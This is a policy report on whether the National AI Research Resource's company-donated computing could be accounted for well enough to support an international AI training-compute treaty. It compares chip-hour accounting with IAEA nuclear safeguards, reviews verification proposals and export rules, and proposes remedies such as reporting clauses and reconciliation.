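The important milestone for companies is the plan for allocations. The pilot's own teams will keep handling allocations unless the center takes over that work. NSF left open whether the center should replace those teams, keep working with them or do some of both. Any change must take at least six months after the PMO approves it, to give users time to adjust. For a change to be finished by September 2028, the PMO would have to approve the plan by about March 2028.

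The plan for statistics comes earlier and may have more effect on records. If the center wants companies to report GPU-hours by type of chip, that plan is the natural place to say so. NSF has not promised to publish either the statistics plan or the execution plan.

NSF can supervise the center much more closely than the center can supervise companies. It may require monthly and quarterly reports. It also expects to review the center after two years, and will use the result to decide how much support the center gets for the rest of the award. If that goes well, NSF may invite the center to apply for another five years.

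By mid-November 2026 the center did not seem to have published any security requirements or a reporting standard for companies. The most visible change was to NAIRR's name. On 12 November, *Building the Future of AI Accessibility* (Hoke, 2026), a UC San Diego article, expanded NAIRR as the "National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing" and described the center's job as coordinating the "Super Intelligence Infrastructure for Science". NSF's *Super Intelligence* page, which the agency was rewriting to follow the September executive order, still listed the "National AI Research Resource Pilot". Neither page suggests that the new words give the center any new powers.

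### The task force's more expensive design

The task force that Congress ordered in 2020 proposed a similar arrangement in its final report of January 2023. A non-government organisation would operate the NAIRR day to day, a program office at NSF would supervise the operator, and a committee of federal agencies would set the direction. Like the Operations Center, the operator would coordinate the other organisations that ran most of the machines.

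The main difference was money. The task force estimated that the NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over its first six years, including $2.25 billion for computing, data and other resources. It wanted federal agencies to choose and fund providers through competitions. It also budgeted $55 million to $65 million a year for the operator, about eight times what the San Diego center will receive, though for a larger job.

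If NSF had paid the companies, it could have required them in each award to report GPU-hours and withheld payment from any that didn't. The pilot asked for donations instead, which got it company machines faster and for almost nothing, but meant it could not enforce its rules this way.

The task force wanted to admit nearly the same groups of researchers as the pilot later did, but it was more specific about security. It recommended one zone for open research and another for sensitive data, with controls based on federal standards and a British framework called the Five Safes. Under that framework, an operator checks the project, the people, the computing environment, the data and the results that leave the system. To check the environment, someone has to examine the provider's machines or trust a certificate from somebody who has. The task force was mainly concerned with private data such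 as medical records, and a similar check on the size of training runs would have needed different measurements.

### What the CREATE AI Act would change

The CREATE AI Act would establish the NAIRR in law. FedScoop reported in 2026 that Senators Martin Heinrich, Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Cory Booker had reintroduced it as S. 4441. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer lead the 2025 House version, H.R. 2385. The NAIRR still had no permanent status in September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

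The version that sponsors introduced in 2023 followed the task force's design closely. It put a program office inside NSF and had that office choose a non-government operator through a competition. It opened the NAIRR to much the same groups of researchers and directed NSF to set minimum security requirements for everyone who interacted with it. It did not create fines or inspections for companies that contributed.

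A law like this would help the center because the security requirements would rest on an act of Congress instead of part of a sentence in a funding notice. NSF could then tell companies that it had to apply them. Congress could also provide money for the program, which would let NSF buy computing when a donor left. But a company that disliked the rules could still stop contributing.

The bill's industry supporters do not seem to expect it to burden companies heavily. FedScoop lists two technology trade groups, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Business Software Alliance, among the bill's backers. It also reports that the bill would offer researchers "structured access" to AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI already provide roughly that in the pilot.

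Congress could directly require companies to report on their customers, whether or not they contribute to the NAIRR. The Commerce Department's proposed rule on cloud customers would do this for some foreign users. The sponsors of the CREATE AI Act have presented it as a way to spread access to AI research, and companies might be less willing to donate if the Act also made them report on their customers.

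## What would an AI treaty require of computing accounts?

No treaty in force limits how much computing a country may use to train AI, and the United States and China are not publicly negotiating one. The best guides to what such a treaty would require are nuclear safeguards, under which governments let inspectors check their accounts of nuclear material, and researchers' proposals for similar checks on AI chips.

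### Where the US–China talks stand

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither measure would require a country to disclose how much computing it uses.

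Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action. But The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes Trump telling other leaders at the same summit that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but that meeting seems very unlikely to produce a limit on training.

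For now, the United States is trying to limit China's computing by withholding chips. That same week, according to AsiaOne, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers rent. The United States can do this without seeing any Chinese records, but a treaty would need accounts from both sides.

### How countries account for uranium

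The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. Its inspectors start from accounts that the country keeps. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) explains that each country with a safeguards agreement must set up a national system of accounting and control, which collects figures from every facility and reports them to the agency. The government remains responsible for that system, even when the faulty records come from a private fuel factory.

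The country first declares all the material it holds. Each facility then keeps accounts for one or more "material balance areas", which are zones where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. The operator also keeps the records that support each entry in the accounts, such as shipping documents, laboratory results and instrument calibrations. If one factory ships a drum as 100 kg of uranium oxide and the next factory measures 95 kg, the accounts must show the 5 kg difference.

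At regular intervals the operator measures the stock and closes the balance. The IAEA, in its Safeguards Glossary, calls the gap **material unaccounted for** (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

Suppose a uranium fuel plant starts the year with 400 kg, receives 1,000 kg and ships 900 kg. According to its books, it should have 500 kg left, but the operator measures 498 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg. That alone is no cause for alarm, because scales and samples are never perfect. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 0.3% at this kind of plant, or 3 kg on the 1,000 kg received. A gap of 12 kg would be four times the expected error, and the inspectors would want an explanation.

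The same percentage error is a larger amount of material at a bigger plant. At 100,000 kg a year, the expected error of 0.3% is 300 kg. The IAEA's figure for plants that recover plutonium from used fuel is higher, at 1%. At a facility that handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero and any gap needs investigating.

Inspectors compare the operator's accounts with the plant's operating records and the government's reports, calculate for themselves how much material should be there, and then check what is there.

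### The same balance for chips

A data center would need two balances, one for its chips and one for their computing time. The chip balance would work much like a nuclear balance for countable items. If a site starts the year with 1,000 chips, receives 200 and scraps 50, inspectors should find 1,150. Chips have serial numbers, so counting them is easier than weighing nuclear powder.

The second balance covers **chip-hours**, which are GPU-hours extended to other makes of AI chip. Inspectors examine the difference between the hours the chips could have worked and the hours of use the operator declares.

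| Nuclear accounts | Computing accounts |
|---|---|
| Material balance area | A data center or a cluster within it |
| Opening and closing stock | Chips on site, by type and serial number |
| Receipts and shipments | Chips delivered, moved or scrapped |
| Measured flows | Chip-hours, checked with power meters or other instruments |
| Material unaccounted for | Chip-hours that no declared work explains |
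| Inspection of stock | Counting chips, checking meters, repeating samples of declared work |

Suppose a company has 1,000 H100s and reports on a 30-day month. The chips could have run for a total of 720,000 hours, but meters show they were idle or off for 80,000. The company declares that it used 220,000 chip-hours to answer customers' questions with a finished model, and the inspectors accept this. It also declares a training run, which the inspectors confirm needed 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

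They still have to convert that FLOP figure to chip-hours. The table shows the result if the chips ran at 35% or 50% of their rated speed.

| | Training at 35% of peak | Training at 50% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours available | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Idle or off | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Answering customers | 220,000 | 220,000 |
| Declared training | 397,000 | 278,000 |
| Unexplained | 23,000 | 142,000 |

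The inspectors have good reason to assume 50%, because a company whose chips ran at that speed could claim 35% and use the difference for a secret job. The 142,000 unexplained hours would be enough for about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly what training GPT-3 took. But an honest company whose software ran at 35% would also be accused of hiding a job.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), proposes that inspectors assume companies use their computing clusters efficiently, because otherwise cheating would be easy. Inspectors would base the assumed efficiency on what similar clusters achieve in practice, which the paper notes is often about 50% for training. They could also help a less efficient company speed up its software, though this would give technical knowledge to a rival country.

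Baker and colleagues describe two other ways to close the balance. One is for inspectors to meter the chips' electricity use and estimate the number of operations from it. This is difficult because the energy per operation depends on the type of calculation and on the chip's temperature and clock speed. Chips also often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they may perform more operations than training requires. A treaty would have to cap that extra work, or a company could disguise a second job as repeated calculations.

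Alternatively, inspectors could check whether power use over time matches the declared work. Detecting a mismatch is the hard part, since a company might disguise one job as another. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) draws on measurements of the current feeding an NVIDIA H200 during training, model use and non-AI work, including training hidden inside declared model use. Such experiments are a useful start, but a data center has thousands of chips, and its operator may be trying to disguise its power use.

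Nuclear inspectors already make a similar inference. A reactor's operating records show how much heat it produced, and the IAEA uses this to work out how much plutonium should have formed in the fuel. In the nuclear case, though, the plutonium still exists and someone can measure it later.

### Where the comparison fails

Computing accounts depend much more than uranium accounts on records made at the time, and on who could have changed them. If an inspector doubts last year's uranium figure, the plant can measure its stock again. Nobody can store a chip-hour or measure it later, and by the time an inspector doubts a computing figure, the chips will have been used for other work.

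*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the inspecting side record a timestamped hash of all data entering or leaving a data center. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. It does not reveal the data, so the operator keeps its secrets, but if inspectors later ask about a job, the operator would have to produce data that match the recorded hashes.

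Inspectors can also check some of the work by repeating it. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the models they train. The developer would record the training steps between snapshots, and inspectors would repeat a sample of them to see whether the results matched. This is the closest equivalent to reweighing uranium in a nuclear inspection. It tests only the work that the developer has declared, so finding undeclared work still requires the balance of chip-hours.

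Repeating a computation requires keeping its data, some of which may be private, such as medical records. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing what users send to a large model costs about 0.01% as much as processing it, so the obstacle is privacy rather than money. They suggest short storage periods, letting owners keep their own data, or exempting small users.

A chip-hour is much harder to interpret than a kilogram of plutonium, since a treaty might restrict only training and the hours alone don't show what the chips were doing. Better algorithms also get more out of each operation, so a limit that prevented dangerous models in one year might not prevent them three years later, even if everyone complied.

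The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept full IAEA safeguards. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, only opened selected civilian facilities voluntarily. An AI treaty would have to be strictest with these two countries, which have had to accept the least under the nuclear system. A better precedent for them may be the arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, under which each country's inspectors checked the other's weapons.

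### What limit would the accounts have to support?

If a treaty only capped the number of chips a country could own, inspectors would need an inventory and a search for hidden chips, but no records of how the chips were used. A cap on the size of training runs would also require usage records. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of enforcement methods, also distinguishes limits on total computing, in FLOP, from limits on processing speed, in FLOP per second. It argues that inspectors would have to verify all computing above the threshold in either case.

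Baker and colleagues deliberately set their threshold high. Their proposal would cover "large-scale" computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months, though they suggest that a cutoff of hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical. At the low end of their definition, 2,000 H100s running for 90 days at 35% of peak would perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

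The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, proposes a much lower limit. Its 2025 draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allow those between 10^22 and 10^24 only under monitoring. Two measures that are not treaties use higher thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risks, and the now-revoked Executive Order 14110 required companies to report training runs above 10^26.

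| Threshold | Source | H100-hours at 35% of peak | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft, monitoring | 8,000 | 4 |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft, ban | 790,000 | 370 |
| About 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Baker and colleagues, low end | 4.3 million | 2,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | 7.9 million | 3,700 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Executive Order 14110 | 79 million | 37,000 |

The choice of threshold largely decides whether a treaty would affect academic research. Baker and colleagues' definition would exclude nearly all university projects. The researchers see this partly as an advantage because it limits government intrusion. A lab running four good chips all summer could reach MIRI's monitoring threshold. MIRI's draft would also put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s under supervision, whatever its use, which would cover many university machines.

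Scher and Thiergart (2024) make a serious argument for a low threshold in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report. They point out that a government trying to evade a treaty would probably spread one large run across many sites. They give a cluster of 5,000 chips as an example of what might contribute to such a run, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. A high threshold could still work if inspectors could tell that several small jobs belonged to the same project, but a determined government would try to hide that connection.

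Measurement error, however, makes large sites harder to check than small ones. If inspectors could account for 95% of the work at a site with 100,000 chips, the other 5% would equal 5,000 chips running full time. Over several months, that would be a large-scale violation by Baker and colleagues' definition. At a site with 1,000 chips, the same error would equal 50 chips. Each small site is easier to account for, but there are many more of them.

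### What cloud companies would have to do

Under Baker and colleagues' plan, large cloud companies would have to declare the chips they own and how customers use them. These declarations would include models, training data and code, so inspectors would have to analyse them on secure computers that release only a result, such as whether a run followed the rules.

Cloud companies could already provide some of this. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that billing data show how powerful a rented cluster was and how long a customer had it. Multiplying the two gives a "compute budget", the most computation the customer could have used. A customer whose budget is below the limit could not have broken it on that cloud, so inspectors would not need to see the project. If the budget is above the limit, the company would also have to classify the work, because a project's total doesn't show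 the size of each run.

A cloud company might help a customer violate the treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies and host governments to report violations, since they would usually notice them before international inspectors did. A provider's failure to report a violation it should have seen would be evidence of its complicity. They also warn that a country outside the treaty could rent its chips to a country inside it, so the treaty would have to include every country that hosts large amounts of computing.

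The accounts would also have to cover scientific computing unrelated to AI. Researchers could move simulations to ordinary processors, or inspectors could examine the code or the way data moves between chips. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could simply look at work that is not sensitive. This would suit many academic projects that intend to publish anyway, though the biologist's scans would need protection even if her results were public.

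### How much of this exists?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on chip metering and proofs of training that are not yet reliable enough to support them. Baker and colleagues similarly expect that operators could get around devices on or near chips until the research improves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure processor beside each chip that would attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computing went into it. Adding up the receipts would give the FLOP behind a finished model, even if its developer had used several clouds.

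Governments could start sooner by relying on people. Inspectors can visit a data center, count its chips and install cameras, and employees can report what they have seen. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often substitute for missing technology, but they assume strong political will, and the companies and governments would have to let the inspectors in. Wasil and colleagues' *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024) also considers methods that need less cooperation, such as satellite images, customs records and monitoring of energy use. These could help find a hidden data center but would reveal little about what went on inside it.

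### Seven tests for treaty-grade accounts

Accounts that another country's inspectors could rely on are "treaty-grade" in the sense used here, which is not an established legal term. A strong result on one test can't make up for a failure on another, because a government that wanted to cheat would choose the weakest point. For a treaty that limits the size of training runs, IAEA practice and the proposals for AI suggest these tests:

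1. Complete inventory: the country declares every AI chip in clusters above an agreed size, with its type, location and owner, and inspectors find no others.
2. Common units: every provider reports chip-hours by type of chip, including idle time, so that inspectors can add up the figures and convert them to FLOP. Dollars and credits are not enough.
3. Identified users: each record leads to a real person and organisation, and inspectors can tell when one group is using several providers.
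4. Classified workloads: the records separate training from other work and show the size of each run, with too few unexplained chip-hours left over for a forbidden one.
5. Records outside the operator's sole control: someone else takes the measurements, or holds a copy or fingerprint made at the time, so the operator can't rewrite them later.
6. Outside inspection: inspectors from another country or an international body can count chips, test meters and repeat samples of declared work, with protection for secrets.
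7. One accountable national authority: a single government body can compel every provider to report, checks what they send, and answers to other countries for the total.

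## Could the company-run part of the NAIRR meet that standard?

On the public evidence, it could not. A company-run allocation does not clearly pass any of the seven tests for treaty-grade accounts, and an NSF-funded university system comes close on only one. The table compares the biologist's project on a company's donated cloud with the same project on a university supercomputer. "No" means the public record suggests a failure. "Unknown" means no public document settles the question, so the companies may do better than the table suggests.

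| Test | Company-run allocation | NSF-funded university system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Complete inventory | No. The program lists no chip counts for company clouds, and no outsider has a full list of a donor's chips | Partly. The program lists the number and model of GPUs in most systems, but not machines outside the program |
| 2. Common units | Unknown. Gifts come in GPU-hours, dollars and tokens, and companies have not published what they report | Partly. Centers report servers and hours for each job, but analysts must work out the GPU-hours and idle time |
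| 3. Identified users | Unknown. CloudBank users have verified ACCESS logins, but companies have not explained how they check people on accounts they open themselves | Mostly. Nearly every job has a username attached, though some gateways don't identify their users |
| 4. Classified workloads | No. Bills don't separate training from simulation or show the size of each run | No. Job logs show the size of a run, but analysts have to guess its purpose |
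| 5. Records outside the operator's sole control | No. The company runs the meter, and the customer's bill comes from the same system | Partly. A team at Buffalo receives the logs, but the center produces them |
| 6. Outside inspection | No. Cloud contracts let companies check their customers, and no treaty or published agreement lets outsiders check the companies | Partly. NSF can question a center, but foreign inspectors have no access |
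| 7. One accountable authority | No. NSF has no published power to make a donor report | Partly. NSF can require reports as a condition of its awards, but nobody answers to other countries for the total |

The university column looks better mainly because NSF pays for the machines. Both columns fail the fourth test, so inspectors still could not tell which jobs were training runs if the whole NAIRR moved onto university systems.

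Even a cooperative company would have trouble with the inventory. Microsoft gets some of its computing from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Those chips could appear in both companies' accounts or in neither.

Records kept in dollars also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. At $3 an hour, $1 million of credits buys about 333,000 hours, but after a 30% rise it buys about 256,000.

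The user test is harder to apply when a project uses several providers. The NAIRR Pilot's 2024 guidance set no upper limit on requests, for one resource or across several, and accepted projects that needed to run at multiple sites. An inspector could add up such a project's computing use only if every provider used the same project number.

### Why the companies' records might be good enough

Cloud companies have a strong reason to measure use accurately, because a company loses money if it counts too few hours and gets complaints from customers if it counts too many. Their meters may therefore be more reliable than a university's job reports, which have no field for GPUs. The incentive is weaker for donated credits, since nobody pays the bill, but researchers would still notice if their credits ran out early.

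The companies also have the software to share these figures. Microsoft's *Get usage data for subscription by resource* describes an interface that partners, such as Azure resellers, can use to retrieve a monthly total for each resource a customer has used. Microsoft could probably give the Operations Center similar figures for NAIRR projects without building a new system.

A few agreements would cover most of the company-run computing. Microsoft and NVIDIA account for $50 million of the roughly $57 million in pledges with a stated value. A treaty that started with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would cover most of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that these five companies owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, and all of them except Oracle are NAIRR partners.

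Companies can also act much faster than a government. If Microsoft learned that a customer was about to cross a treaty limit, it could stop the training run that day. An international inspector would have to report a suspicion and wait for the country to respond, and the model might be finished by then.

Dividing authority has some advantages. The PI writes the proposal, the company meters the chips, ACCESS may record the logins, and NSF keeps the list of awards. Several of them would have to give the same false account to disguise a large run as a NAIRR project. The division also protects researchers, because the biologist's cloud company doesn't need to read her reports and NSF doesn't need to see her patients' scans.

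Nuclear inspectors benefit from the same kind of independence when they compare one factory's shipping records with the next factory's receipts, but they have a legal right to see both. In the NAIRR, nobody seems to have the job of comparing the records or the right to demand them.

### What happens when an inspector asks a question

Suppose the United States had signed a treaty capping training runs, and a Chinese inspector asked whether a NAIRR project on Azure had exceeded the cap in January. NSF could provide the project's abstract and award size, and Microsoft would have the GPU-hours. Only the biologist could explain what she had trained. If she had also used a university machine, the inspector would need that center's logs too.

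If the answers didn't match, the Operations Center could ask questions and NSF could refuse the biologist's next request, but someone would have to persuade Microsoft to stop the run. NSF also couldn't answer for Microsoft's figures, as a government does for a private factory's under nuclear safeguards, because it has no published right to receive or check them.

The companies would also be reporting on their own business. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gets most of its computing from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Amazon and Google. A cap on training would affect these developers most, and they are among the largest customers of companies that donate to the NAIRR. A cloud company that overlooked a forbidden run could keep billions of dollars in revenue, whereas a university center would gain little by misreporting a job.

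### A few hours of a very large fleet

Inspectors use the word **diversion** for moving something from a permitted use to a forbidden one. A company could divert computing by training a forbidden model on chips outside the NAIRR, or by labelling the training run as NAIRR research. Exact accounts of donated computing would not help with the first, because the companies donate only a small part of the computing they own.

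Epoch AI measures capacity in **H100-equivalents**, the number of H100s with the same peak speed as a given set of chips. It estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If five companies owned 71% of these, they had about 14.2 million. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Google's share at around 5 million, and Epoch AI puts Meta's at 2.3 million. That leaves about 6.9 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, or 2.3 million each if split equally. Microsoft probably has more than Oracle, so 2 million is a cautious guess for Microsoft.

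| Company | Pledge to the NAIRR | Scale of the company's computing | How long the pledge would last at that scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $20 million, or 6.7 million GPU-hours at $3 | About 2 million H100-equivalents | 3.3 hours |
| Voltage Park | 1 million GPU-hours | About 24,000 H100s | 42 hours |
| OpenAI | Up to $1.25 million of model access | $16 billion spent on cloud computing in 2025 | 41 minutes |

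The OpenAI row compares dollars, not chips, and it overstates the gift if OpenAI valued it at the prices it charges customers. The row also relies on press reports of OpenAI's spending, which Epoch AI used to check its own estimate.

A small error in accounting for Microsoft's whole fleet would matter far more than a large error in its NAIRR records. If inspectors could account for 99% of two million chips, 20,000 would be unaccounted for. Running at 35% of peak for 90 days, those chips would perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. All of Microsoft's NAIRR credits would buy at most about 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

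Public estimates are much too rough to detect those 20,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate for the chips Google designs itself ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The number in use is also uncertain because new chips can take weeks or months to install. Of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in use if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

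Heavy unexplained use also would not by itself prove that someone was cheating. The five frontier developers with the most computing probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller AI companies, systems that recommend videos and products, scientific models and many other ordinary uses.

### When research becomes a label

The other route matters if a treaty exempts academic research, because a company could then run its own training job, record it as a NAIRR project and leave it out of the total. No public evidence suggests any company has done this. It would be most likely in a Deep Partnership, where company engineers already work with the research team and the company chooses the subject.

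How much a company could hide this way depends on the treaty's limit. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, as in MIRI's draft agreement, a forbidden run would need about 790,000 H100-hours, which would cost $2.4 million at $3 an hour. A single exempt award could cover that, since Microsoft offered $3.5 million for one project. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, a forbidden run would cost about $24 million, slightly more than Microsoft's entire $20 million pledge.

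Inspectors could catch the cruder false claims. If Microsoft claimed that 20,000 chips had been used for NAIRR research for 90 days, that would be 43 million GPU-hours, more than six times its pledge. The program publishes its awards, so inspectors could require every exempt hour to match one of them and cap each company's total. A treaty could also exempt only small training runs, whoever carried them out, which would remove the reason to lie about a run's purpose.

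The United States has just created a similar loophole in its export controls. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting the computing that overseas data centers provide to Chinese companies. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, the rule exempts data centers that provide it only for commercial recommender systems, if the exporter reports the arrangement. But many of these systems are now large transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, so an inspector who looked only at the chips might struggle to tell a recommender system from a language model.

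### Six possible remedies

The first three remedies could improve the NAIRR's own records quickly. The others would be needed to reach the rest of a company's fleet.

| Remedy | Who would need new legal power | Cost to researchers | Would donors leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting clauses in contribution agreements | Nobody, if the company signs | Consent to share usage records | Unlikely over monthly totals |
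| A shared usage format | Nobody | Little, if records use project numbers instead of names | Unlikely |
| Reconciliation by the Operations Center | Nobody, if companies and researchers consent | Questions about mismatches, and perhaps a wait for later credits | Unlikely |
| Outside audits | Nobody for voluntary audits; probably Congress for foreign inspectors | Auditors might see private data | Probably, if audits went beyond NAIRR projects |
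| Duties to know customers | Probably the Commerce Department, for US customers | Identity checks and slower access for some | Leaving would not help them, because the duty would cover every cloud |
| Tamper-resistant metering | Probably Congress, for private chips | Fewer suitable machines at first | Probably, if only NAIRR projects required it |

NSF could ask each company to report monthly GPU-hours by chip type, the number of active users and any accounts it had suspended. This is a good time to ask because the pilot is becoming a permanent service. Researchers would have to consent, which they could do on the application.

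NSF has little leverage over donors, but it controls the credit they get. Its public list shows what each company pledged. If NSF also published what each company had reported delivering, a company that reported nothing would have a blank next to its name. The new export rule is harsher about missing information, according to WilmerHale. If an overseas data center can't or won't give an exporter enough information to check compliance, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation.

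Companies would probably accept monthly totals. They might object to reporting suspended accounts, which could embarrass them or reveal how they detect misuse. NSF could start with the totals and ask for the rest later.

A useful shared format would record each job's project number, chip model, number of chips, and start and end times. It would also record whether the job was training, fine-tuning, answering questions or something else. The Operations Center could write this format as part of its work on statistics, without any new powers. University centers would have to change their job reports too.

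The format should keep the original chip-hours even if it also converts them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI warns that its conversions are approximate, because chips with the same rated speed can differ in memory and software. If inspectors later found a better conversion rate, they could apply it to the old records.

Job-level records would require more detail than the monthly totals that Microsoft's partners can retrieve, and they would reveal more about researchers. A competitor who saw a lab's jobs might guess that it was about to finish a large model. Using project numbers would hide the names, but the program already publishes each PI's name beside the allocation, so anyone with access to the list of numbers could match them to the names. The bigger weakness is that the researcher or the company would supply the training label, and a standard format would not make that label accurate.

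Reconciliation would compare the computing time a company reports with the work the PI describes. Suppose a project receives $500,000 in credits and the company reports 150,000 H100-hours, but the PI's final report describes fine-tuning that took similar teams 10,000 hours. The other 140,000 hours could have supplied about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, more than half of what training GPT-3 took. The PI may have a good explanation, such as failed experiments, but someone should ask for it.

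If half of the program's 900 teams used company machines and each of those teams needed an hour of checking a month, the work would take 5,400 hours a year, or about three full-time employees. The center could afford this, though those employees would make up nearly a tenth of the staff its budget is likely to pay for.

The separate evaluator that NSF may fund might be a better choice for this work, because the San Diego center has a conflict of interest. To make researchers respond, the program could hold back part of an allocation until the team explained its use, as ACCESS does. A slow reviewer would then delay honest projects, so most projects would need automatic approval.

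Reconciliation would have caught the biologist only if her commercial model had used far more computing than she reported. It would not detect a run on chips that the company never linked to the NAIRR.

Outside firms that already audit cloud companies' security could check that NAIRR usage reports match billing records and that those records match actual use of the machines. This would not require a new law if the company agreed. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a more lenient one, and another country would have little reason to trust the company or its auditor.

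Foreign inspectors would need access to private data centers, which would almost certainly take an act of Congress. A precedent is the 1998 law that Congress passed to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. It lets international inspectors into private US chemical plants, with a warrant if the owner refuses. China has also joined the convention, so both countries have accepted inspections of private industry in at least one field.

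Medical records and other sensitive data would complicate any audit. Dahan and colleagues explained that NAIRR applicants already have to mention personal health information, proprietary data and export-controlled code in their proposals. The program could use those answers to send ordinary projects to a normal audit and sensitive ones to a secure facility. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead NAIRR Secure, a part of the program that is exploring such facilities.

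Fleet-wide inspection is the voluntary remedy most likely to drive donors away. Microsoft might let an auditor see its NAIRR accounts, but it probably wouldn't open two million chips to inspection to make a $20 million gift. If it left, the program would lose the gift and inspectors would still know nothing about the fleet. A law covering every large cloud company would avoid this problem, because a company couldn't escape the audit by leaving the NAIRR.

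### Duties on cloud companies to know their customers

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and others, makes the fullest case for giving this work to cloud companies. It would have them keep records, verify identities, help the government check what large customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. It also considers how to regulate the companies, since they can be negligent or dishonest. Baker and colleagues' later proposal relies less on trust in the companies, since inspectors would check more than their records.

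The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have taken a first step by requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers. Crowell's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, another law firm's summary, adds that they would have had to make sure their foreign resellers did the same. Without that requirement, someone could buy Azure time from a reseller that didn't check who they were. But the rule has stalled. An April 2026 copy of Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed it as under review two years after the consultation closed.

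The November 2026 export rule goes further in some ways. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. An exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. Sites that work together count as one data center, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting its work among them. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also applies when the direct customer trains a model for a restricted company.

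The limit is 12 million on a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so one H100 scores about 15,800 and the limit is roughly 760 H100s. A customer just below the limit could still perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, twice the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

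None of this seems to apply to the NAIRR. WilmerHale describes a license for exports to foreign countries, and the NAIRR's companies mostly serve American universities, presumably from data centers in the United States. Even if the same limit applied within the United States, the largest known NAIRR awards would probably stay under it. NVIDIA's dedicated clusters had 256 chips, and Microsoft's largest awards could run about 190 H100s continuously for the length of a project.

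The Commerce Department would probably need new authority from Congress to extend these duties to American customers. WilmerHale doubts that the department has the authority for everything in the current rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to remote computing, which has not become law. A court might therefore strike down part of the rule.

The main burden of identity checks on researchers would be the time they take. ACCESS already verifies its users, so a cloud company could accept its logins instead of collecting passports from a class of 150 students. Foreign students would be most likely to face extra questions and delays. Congress could limit both problems by requiring the checks only above a certain number of chips, which would exempt classes and most university projects.

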